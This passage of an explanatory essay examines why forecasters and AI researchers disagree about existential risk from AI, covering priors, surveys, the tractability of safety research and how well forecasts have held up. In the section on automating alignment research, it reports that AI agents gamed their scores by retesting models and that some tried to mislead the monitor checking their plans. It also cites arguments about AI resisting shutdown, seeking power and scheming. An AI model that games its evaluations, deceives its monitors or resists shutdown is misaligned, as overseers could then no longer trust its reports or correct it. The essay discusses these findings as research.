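**Society's response.** Sceptics expected people to react strongly to early accidents, and one compared people to an immune system. Concerned participants answered that regulation usually comes after the harm, that competition discourages caution, and that efforts to control nuclear weapons and climate change have fallen short. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This gives some support to both views, because the government was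 willing to act but did so only after the models' release.

Splitting an estimate into steps can make it too high or too low. Teshi, a concerned participant, observed that sceptics tend to list everything that must go wrong for people to die out, while the concerned list everything that must go right for people to survive. If survival needs three things, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 73% and the risk is 27%. A consistent forecaster should reach the same answer from either list. Estimates from a list of failures come out too low if the forecaster leaves out other routes to disaster or forgets that failures tend to occur together. For instance, a society that misses the signs that an AI system has dangerous goals is also less likely to stop it in time.

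### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. The harms, all caused by AI, were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives the median estimate of the chance of at least one of them. Medians do not have to add up to the total.

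| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Two changes produced this agreement. Counting more kinds of harm before 2100 raised the sceptics' estimate so much that the ratio between the groups fell from about 170 to less than 5, although the gap widened from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period to a thousand years then cut the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points. By either measure, the sceptics appear to think AI could do terrible damage, but they expect it later and in a less final form.

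Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk was high. However, there is little reason to put much weight on the exact figures for the year 3023, because most research on the accuracy of human forecasts covers political events no more than two years ahead.

### How much the speed of progress explains

If people disagreed about catastrophe only because they expected AI to advance at different speeds, they should agree once they all assume the same speed. In May and June 2026, the institute's LEAP panel forecast the risk of catastrophe under different scenarios for the speed of AI progress. Catastrophe here means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans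 at both mental and physical tasks.

With slow progress, the median expert gave such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The panel also forecast the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put that chance at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, the share attributed to AI was roughly 30%.

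The Forecasting Research Institute published only medians for these questions, so nobody can calculate from them how much disagreement would remain if everyone assumed the same speed of progress. But if everyone accepted the median expert's forecasts for 2100, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and disagreed only about which scenario was coming, their estimates would differ at most fivefold. In 2023, the groups' estimates of the chance that AI would kill 60% of people differed 32-fold, and removing a factor of five would still leave them more than sixfold apart. The comparison is rough because the events and the people differ, but it suggests that timelines explain only part of the disagreement about risk.

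The panel's written reasons suggest that some of the remaining difference between estimates comes from disagreement about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. There was also less disagreement about whether smaller disasters would happen. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

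### Why the same evidence moves people differently

The fourth explanation Rosenberg and colleagues considered is that the groups disagree about the world in general, and so start with different priors. A prior is the probability a person assigns before considering a particular piece of evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities, multiplies the prior odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not.

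Suppose researchers make a discovery that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. A person who starts with a 25% estimate that the danger is real has odds of 1 to 3, which become 10 to 3, or about 77%. A person who starts at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which become 10 to 999, or about 1%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence. The table continues the calculation for further independent discoveries of the same strength.

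| Alarming discoveries | Start at 25% | Start at 0.1% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.1% | 25 |
| One | 77% | 1% | 76 |
| Two | 97% | 9% | 88 |
| Three | 99.7% | 50% | 50 |

Alarming evidence can therefore move two reasonable people's estimates further apart before it brings them together. Reassuring evidence brings them together faster. A finding that is ten times more likely if there is no danger than if there is would cut an estimate of 25% to about 3% and one of 0.1% to 0.01%, leaving a gap of only about three percentage points.

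Forecasts from the 2023 project follow this pattern. Yael, from the concerned group, put the probability of catastrophe at 22.9%, and the sceptic Blake put it at 0.2%. If METR found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%. If METR had not found this by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would hardly change. The question is useful mainly because a reassuring answer would make concerned people less worried.

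The calculation assumes that both people agree on what the evidence means, and often they do not. The institute asked all 22 participants how their estimates would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said their estimates of the risk would rise, eight said they would fall, and four said they would stay the same. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

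The groups also disagreed about whom to believe. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters changed their minds.

Robert Aumann proved a theorem, described in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, that perfectly rational people who start with identical priors cannot disagree if each one's conclusion, and everyone's rationality, is common knowledge among them. The forecasters knew each other's estimates, but they evidently had different priors and did not fully trust each other's reasoning. The theorem therefore gives neither group a reason to conclude from their lasting disagreement that the other must have made a mistake.

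Ignorance may also account for some of the gap. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on up to three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6, and a single number leaves out that range. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers will answer near the bottom of such a range, and a worried person who counts every danger that nobody has ruled out will answer near the top. A range from 0.1% to 20% might describe what people know about AI more accurately than either end, though it is harder to use in a decision.

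### Two starting points

Forecasters often take their starting estimate from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to suggest how often an event happens. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived. For example, large mammals died out on most continents as humans spread.

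The sceptics' starting point can produce a number close to their median. Humans have survived for roughly 3,000 centuries. If an event has never happened in n trials, a standard rule puts its chance in the next trial at 1/(n + 2), which here gives 0.03% per century. But none of those centuries contained machines more intelligent than people, so the record mostly reflects other dangers. The record is also biased, because nobody would be here to count the centuries if humans had died out.

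Assuming that change will be slow has led to poor predictions about AI research. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, about ten years too late. The same assumption has led to better predictions of how long factories and offices take to adopt new technology. This supports the sceptics' view that powerful AI will spread slowly, but it gives weaker support to the view that AI will be safe once it has spread.

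The concerned group's reference class also has problems. Humans drove many large animals to extinction, but most less intelligent species are still here, including rats, crows and Blake's cockroaches. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arose. Nearly all the surviving species have lost control to humans, however. Wild gorillas, for example, survive only where people leave them enough forest. The comparison therefore supports a fear of losing power to AI better than a fear of extinction, which is what the institute asked about.

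The many extinctions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all followed the spread of one species. People choose how to train AI and can test it before they release it, whereas mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them. That control is reassuring only if training reliably produces the goals that developers want, and the two groups disagree about whether it does.

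A recorded conversation between Blake and a concerned participant called Wesley shows how much risk estimates depend on starting assumptions. Blake agreed that existing safeguards did not look sufficient and was unsure whether anyone would invent better ones in time, but put the risk at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why nearly all of those should turn out well for humans. Blake assumed that humans would survive unless something specific went wrong, while Wesley thought that survival was not the default in a world with much more intelligent machines.

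Someone who is unsure which starting point is right will find it hard to keep their estimate at 0.1%, because giving even a 10% chance to a view that puts the risk at 20% produces an estimate of at least 2%. The sceptics reasonably reply that the same method would assign a probability of 1% or 2% to almost any well-argued prophecy of doom, and most such prophecies have been wrong. This reply is strongest against theories with no evidence behind them. It will be weaker if tests show AI systems resisting shutdown or seeking power, which is the kind of evidence the sceptics said would change their minds.

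### Whether the dispute is about values

People might also disagree about AI risk because they care about different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (*Why They Disagree*, 2025, revised 2026) looked for such moral differences in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features interviews with many scientists and technology executives.

They used three AI models to break the guests' arguments into premises. Two models worked separately, and a third compared and combined their results. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement, and added premises the speaker seemed to assume but didn't state. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and identified where each pair conflicted. Finally, they separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the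 two sides settled another disagreement.

Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the root disagreements about existential risk, and forecasts another 26%. Claims about current facts made up 19%, although they were the most common kind of premise. Value judgements made up 11%. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about what AI will do. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems protecting people from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks permanently controlling a superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine, and that people would get no second chance after a failure.

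In the debate over AI companions, by contrast, value judgements made up about a third of disagreements, many of them over whether a relationship with a machine can count as real. Few arguments came from that debate, so the higher share could be due to chance, but it suggests that the method can detect moral disagreement where it exists.

The study has several weaknesses. The guests on one podcast do not represent all AI experts, and most of the paired speakers were not answering each other. Speakers left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but that check did not cover the harder step of deciding where two arguments conflict. The labels also do not record how much a speaker trusts a long theoretical argument, which Rosenberg and colleagues found to be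 one of the main differences between their groups.

Koçak and colleagues cite the 2023 collaboration as independent support for their conclusion. The support is limited because the institute asked how likely a catastrophe was, and people with opposite values could give the same answer. Values matter more when people decide what to do about the risk. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

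## Whether researchers think the risk deserves priority now

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about a danger that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had described in 2014. Russell argued that people cannot easily specify everything they care about when they give a powerful AI system a goal, and that the system will often push whatever they leave out to an extreme. If its only goal is to deliver parcels across a city quickly, it has no reason to slow down for pedestrians. Russell also expected any sufficiently capable system to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both would help it complete its task.

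AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 54% of respondents considered Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. On a separate question, 70% said that society should give AI safety research more priority. Yet only 31% thought it more valuable to work on Russell's problem today than on other problems in AI, while 39% thought it equally valuable and 30% less valuable. About 1,320 people answered each of the questions about importance and value. If they were the same people, at least 23% considered the problem very important but did not think it more valuable to work on today.

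### How an important problem can be a poor use of time

A problem's importance is how much harm solving it would prevent, and its difficulty is how much work a full solution needs. Its tractability is how much a given amount of extra work would reduce the problem. The value of working on the problem today depends on its importance, its tractability, and whether the same work would achieve more later.

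A difficult problem can be tractable if every experiment brings some progress, and so many people may already work on an easy problem that adding one more would be a poor choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that solving any one of the three problems below would cut the risk of a catastrophe by five percentage points, and that a donor can pay for 100 extra researchers.

| Problem | Chance of a solution without them | Chance with them | Cut in risk (percentage points) |
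|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, but experiments bring steady progress | 10% | 14% | 0.2 |
| Easy, and many people already work on it | 95% | 96% | 0.05 |
| Difficult, and nobody knows where to start | 1% | 1.1% | 0.005 |

The problems are equally important, but the researchers would achieve 40 times as much on the most tractable one as on the least tractable. Timing matters too. If the same people could raise the chance of solving the most tractable problem to 18% by starting in five years with better tools, the donor should wait, but waiting would be useless if the catastrophe might come in three years.

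### Explaining the 2023 answers

Respondents may have thought it was too early to work on Russell's problem. Their combined forecast put machines that beat people at every task 24 years away. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits, and respondents considered "take actions to attain power", the kind of behaviour Russell's argument relies on, the least likely. But timing doesn't seem to explain everything, because researchers' sense of urgency didn't follow changes in the forecast. The forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the answers about Russell's problem kept the same pattern. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast moved by only one year, yet researchers came to see the problem as more urgent. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), only a third rated it at least as valuable to work on as other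 problems, compared with 70% in 2023.

They may also have thought alignment too hard to solve, either for now or permanently, as a reader's comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog suggests. AI Impacts has not published figures showing whether respondents who rated the problem harder also rated it less valuable to work on. But researchers in 2022 and 2023 considered the problem both harder and more urgent than those in 2016 did, so greater difficulty does not seem to have discouraged them.

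Another possibility is that researchers think safety is someone else's job, since the question about priority was about what society should do. A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers gives some evidence against this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two-thirds of them thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. However, someone can accept responsibility for their own products without wanting to take up safety research.

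The best explanation is that the questions covered different topics. AI Impacts' examples of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret, proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, and studying policy. A researcher who found Russell's argument weak could still want more of all three. The value question also compared Russell's problem with other problems in AI, which respondents had chosen to spend their careers on, so "as valuable" is not a low rating.

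The word "valuable" is also ambiguous, since it could mean how much a problem matters or how much one more researcher would achieve. In the first sense, a respondent who thinks Russell's problem matters as much as a typical problem in AI, but has a tenth as many people working on it, could answer "as valuable" and still want many more people to work on it. In the second sense, the same answer implies that the current division of effort within AI is about right.

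Despite the support for safety research, many respondents in the same survey seem to have regarded Russell's problem as a good research topic rather than an emergency. Fifty-five percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents also disagreed about which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 38% choosing a faster pace and 35% a slower one.

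### What researchers name without a prompt

For UCL's survey in June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. They offered no payment, and 7.6% responded. The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

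No single worry dominated. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%. By contrast, when AI Impacts asked directly about the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10% or more.

When a survey asks an open question about people's one main worry, almost every answer gets a low percentage. UCL also gave the same researchers a list of possible harms and let them choose several, and 77% chose misinformation (Tech Brew, 2025), almost nine times the share who named it in the open question. The 3.4% figure therefore does not mean that the other 96.6% were unconcerned about extinction. AI Impacts' questions have the opposite effect, because they require a number even from people who would never have raised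 the subject.

The choice of categories also affects the ranking. O'Donovan and colleagues counted existential risk separately from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). All five together come to at most 12%, which would put them above malicious use. But merging categories raises the totals for other worries too, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of bad or careless use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes that few of these answers described a specific misuse. Someone who wrote "misuse" might have meant spam or an engineered virus.

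Researchers' expectations about the technology influenced what they wrote. About half agreed that AGI was inevitable, although UCL did not define the term. Those who agreed were roughly five times as likely as those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment, and a fifth as likely to name hype.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their survey cannot establish that, because it measured worry, not what additional work on each risk would achieve. If few people think about a serious problem, one more researcher may be especially useful. Grace had made a related point to Scientific American, that the different concerns together are a reason for care.

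Experts may also fear a catastrophe while paying attention to a present danger. The University of Queensland (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on AI risk, run with the research group MIT FutureTech. Participants assessed 24 predefined categories. They gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years, but placed AI cyberattacks among the top priorities. Because the participants specialise in risk, their estimates are weak evidence of what a typical AI researcher thinks.

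### The case for waiting

Someone who thinks AI could be very dangerous may still believe that safety research today is mostly wasted. Methods that work on current models may fail on future systems if their designs differ. Later researchers will also have better tools. If AI makes safety researchers ten times as fast by 2028, a project that takes a year now will take about five weeks then, so a donor might do better to save the money.

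The usual reply is that some work needs lead time because people must learn the field, some experiments take months however clever the researchers are, and governments are slow to write rules. Waiting also makes sense only if there is a useful period between the tools becoming good and the danger arriving. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, that period could be very short.

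Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both arguments. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery of the user and obedience to harmful requests, in small open models. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the score to choose the next method.

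The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that the new training closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If training raises a model's score on an honesty test from 60% to 80%, it closes half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean, so that a large gain on one test could not hide a failure on another. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on a second counts as √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, while an ordinary average would give 50%.

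The agents reduced all ten faults, including on tests they had never seen, and their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for methods that human researchers proposed. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods per fault, and the best of 150 noisy scores tends to overstate how well the method works. For every fault, the retrained model became somewhat worse at following detailed instructions, by around ten percentage points in half the cases, though none of the drops was large enough to fail the study's statistical check.

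Chen and colleagues also had one model help to align a more capable one, which is closer to the problem that worries people. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on a test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

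This supports the case for waiting. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so some of the work that people do by hand today will soon be cheap. But the agents relied on tests that people had already built for each fault. When Chen and colleagues gave them only one test to improve, the gains did not carry over to others. For a fault that nobody can measure, the agents would have no score to improve. People should therefore find such faults and build tests for them early, even if they expect AI to do most of the remaining work.

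The results also make it harder to argue that the whole problem is intractable. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. But an exciting direction might still not help with a system much more intelligent than its makers. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that harder faults may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment much slower.

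### When the hardest goal has to shrink

Some problems within a single subject can be more tractable than others, as in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team stopped aiming to explain neural networks completely and turned to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that describing a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for monitoring models that customers use, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

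About 61% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey seem to have anticipated the difficulty. They thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Concluding from this that interpretability research was a waste of time would have been too pessimistic, because a partial result turned out to be useful. The change also shows how expected timelines affect priorities, since an 18-month limit makes most sense for a team that thinks it may not have much longer.

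### How well anyone can judge the work

Estimates of tractability depend on knowing which research is likely to help. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience used a 1-to-5 scale to score 135 safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Their preferences between pairs of proposals matched 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

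The researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's new preferences with those of researchers who had not been in the same discussion. Agreement was still only 49% overall. It reached 68% when the person felt strongly confident, but that happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. The team then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other. In these unusually clear cases, other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

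AI models did worse even on the clear cases. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. Newer models have not obviously improved. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and one below it. AI can therefore already do some safety research but cannot tell which safety research is worth doing.

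The researchers in *TASTE* had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that this was only about ten minutes per proposal. A funder would normally take longer and might judge better. The proposals also all came from one AI model, and if they were similar in quality, there were few differences for the researchers to agree on. Nobody carried out the projects, so even the 77% measures whether researchers agreed, not whether they were right. Until someone does, a confident claim that safety research is tractable or hopeless needs more evidence than one expert's impression.

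*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a way around the difficulty. Automated researchers would start with experiments whose results people can check, including experiments on how to evaluate AI's work, and people would use the findings to supervise the rest of the research. The plan is riskier if the automated researchers are scheming, meaning that they hide their real aims while appearing to cooperate. Chen and colleagues' agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was crude, such as retesting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but some agents tried to mislead the monitor that checked their plans.

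### What researchers did

Career choices involve sacrifice, so they might seem to show what people believe better than survey answers do. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Bengio's open letter of 8 October urged others to resign too.

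Others with similar fears stayed in their positions. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. Christiano also remains on OpenAI's board.

The main argument for safety researchers staying at AI companies is access to unreleased models. An outsider could not have run the experiment on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had not released it. Benton, who co-wrote *TASTE* at Anthropic, gave up that access by moving to METR. A safety researcher inside a company may also be able to delay a dangerous release, and someone less careful might replace them if they left. But methods that make a model better behaved also make it easier to sell, and the income pays for the next, more capable model. A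 respected safety team can also make a company look more responsible than it is.

These arguments depend on what would happen if a particular person left, and hardly at all on how large the danger is. An employee who puts the risk at 20% should stay if their presence lowers it and leave if their work mainly speeds up the company. Someone who puts it at 2% could reach the same answer.

Suppose that in a given year 6% of employees who put the risk above 10% resign, while 4% of their colleagues resign for ordinary reasons such as pay or family. By Bayes' rule, a resignation multiplies by 1.5 the odds that the person was worried about the risk. If half of the staff were worried, the probability that a given employee was worried rises from 50% to 60% if they resign, but falls only to 49.5% if they stay, because nearly everybody stays, whatever they believe.

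A researcher's public explanation for resigning is better evidence of their views than the resignation itself, but only if it addresses the risk, as Coxon's did. Robinson complained about OpenAI's culture, which someone could do while thinking extinction very unlikely. News coverage also gives a distorted sample, because researchers who resign with a warning make headlines, and those who leave for a better salary, or stay and worry, usually don't.

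## How to judge which experts to trust

A person who cannot assess the technical arguments, and who learns little from which researchers resign, needs other ways to decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, a philosophy paper that does not mention AI, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over a rival without becoming an expert too. A novice can consider each expert's arguments, how many other experts agree, the expert's qualifications and third-party assessments of their competence, what the expert stands to gain, and how often the expert has been right before. Goldman concludes that novices can sometimes choose well, and that past record may be their best evidence.

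### Arguments, agreement and credentials

Most steps in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check them. But a novice can watch how a debate goes. Suppose Ann rebuts every piece of evidence that Ben offers, while Ben never answers Ann's. Goldman regards this as some evidence that Ann knows more, even if the audience cannot judge the rebuttals. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, because debaters can practise them.

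Checking whether experts can answer objections rarely shows which side to trust on AI, because both sides have answers. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned group replied to each other for eight weeks, and each could describe the other's best arguments. The test also favours replies that fit any objection. One person can say that a superintelligence would find a way around any obstacle, and another can say of every new AI result that it isn't real intelligence. Neither reply shows any knowledge of the subject. A better sign is a specific answer that could turn out to be wrong, such as Erdil's forecast that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any game on Steam.

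Counting experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A modest majority is therefore weak evidence for its view, since the minority may be more reliable or more independent. Agreement between opponents is more informative. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams both regard alignment as unsolved, even though each had reason to look for mistakes in the other's claims.

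Goldman treats a qualification as another form of agreement, because it shows that established experts thought the holder had mastered their methods and facts. A qualification is useful only if the field has the knowledge in question. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals' expertise was doubtful despite their credentials. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can build and test models, but no university certifies people in predicting when AI will surpass humans or what will happen after that. Bengio and LeCun disagree about AI risk despite having similar honours.

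Credentials don't protect people from ordinary errors of judgement. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. In AI Impacts' survey, for example, researchers' forecasts differed by 69 years depending on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations.

### The 2022 tournament

Goldman argues that novices can check an expert's record even in a field they do not understand, because many claims become easy to check with time. Today only an astronomer can say whether people in Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions correctly, a novice can infer that the person knows something, without understanding how the predictions were made.

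Some AI forecasts have now reached that stage. The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI actually achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

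| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. All four results depended largely on how fast language models improved, so together they could be little stronger evidence than a single result. Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but that calculation is valid only if the results were independent.

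The climate questions make it seem less likely that the experts' advantage came from insight. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, and this time it made them less accurate. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI happened to advance rapidly, though two subjects are too few to be sure.

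The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose score would have placed them at about the third percentile of participants. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions but misses any change that does occur.

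The groups disagreed much more about the distant future. In *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In a later survey, around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people who follow AI closely to forecast a single year. It recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

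| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
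| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good. The largest miss was on hacking, where many forecasters who explained their predictions expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might bring more scrutiny.

The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew 4.8-fold, so even someone who started from the correct figure and expected it to triple would have predicted too little, at $19.2 billion. The same people expected far more public concern than there was. Their accuracy on benchmarks did not extend to AI's effects in the world, even within the same year.

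About half of the forecasters expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. They were about as accurate as those who expected this later, whose slight lead could be chance. Epoch AI points out that people can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may doubt that benchmarks are good evidence of how close such machines are. Erdil and Lifland differ partly on this point. The comparison also left out most real sceptics. Nine in ten of the forecasters expected such machines by 2040, so even most of the later group expected them sooner than the typical AI researcher does.

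In 2026, AI overtook several forecasts within weeks. Eighteen days after LEAP's spring survey opened, METR published a result for Mythos Preview that already covered 84% of the increase in the 80% time horizon that the panel's experts expected by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had come third out of the 421 forecasters, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that her mid-January forecast of time horizons for the whole year already looked clearly too low by early March.

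According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median date for AI reaching 80% success on eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts, so the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on this measure. A non-specialist who learned from the 2022 tournament that superforecasters underestimate AI, and adjusts for it, might now be correcting an error that superforecasters no longer make.

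### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because its scenario includes dates and numbers. Its authors measure its accuracy by comparing the pace of real progress with the scenario's. If the scenario reaches some level of AI in six months and reality takes eight, reality is moving at 75% of the scenario's pace.

Early in 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that overall progress was moving at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion, but the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. In November, they calculated that the part of the acceleration due to AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario.

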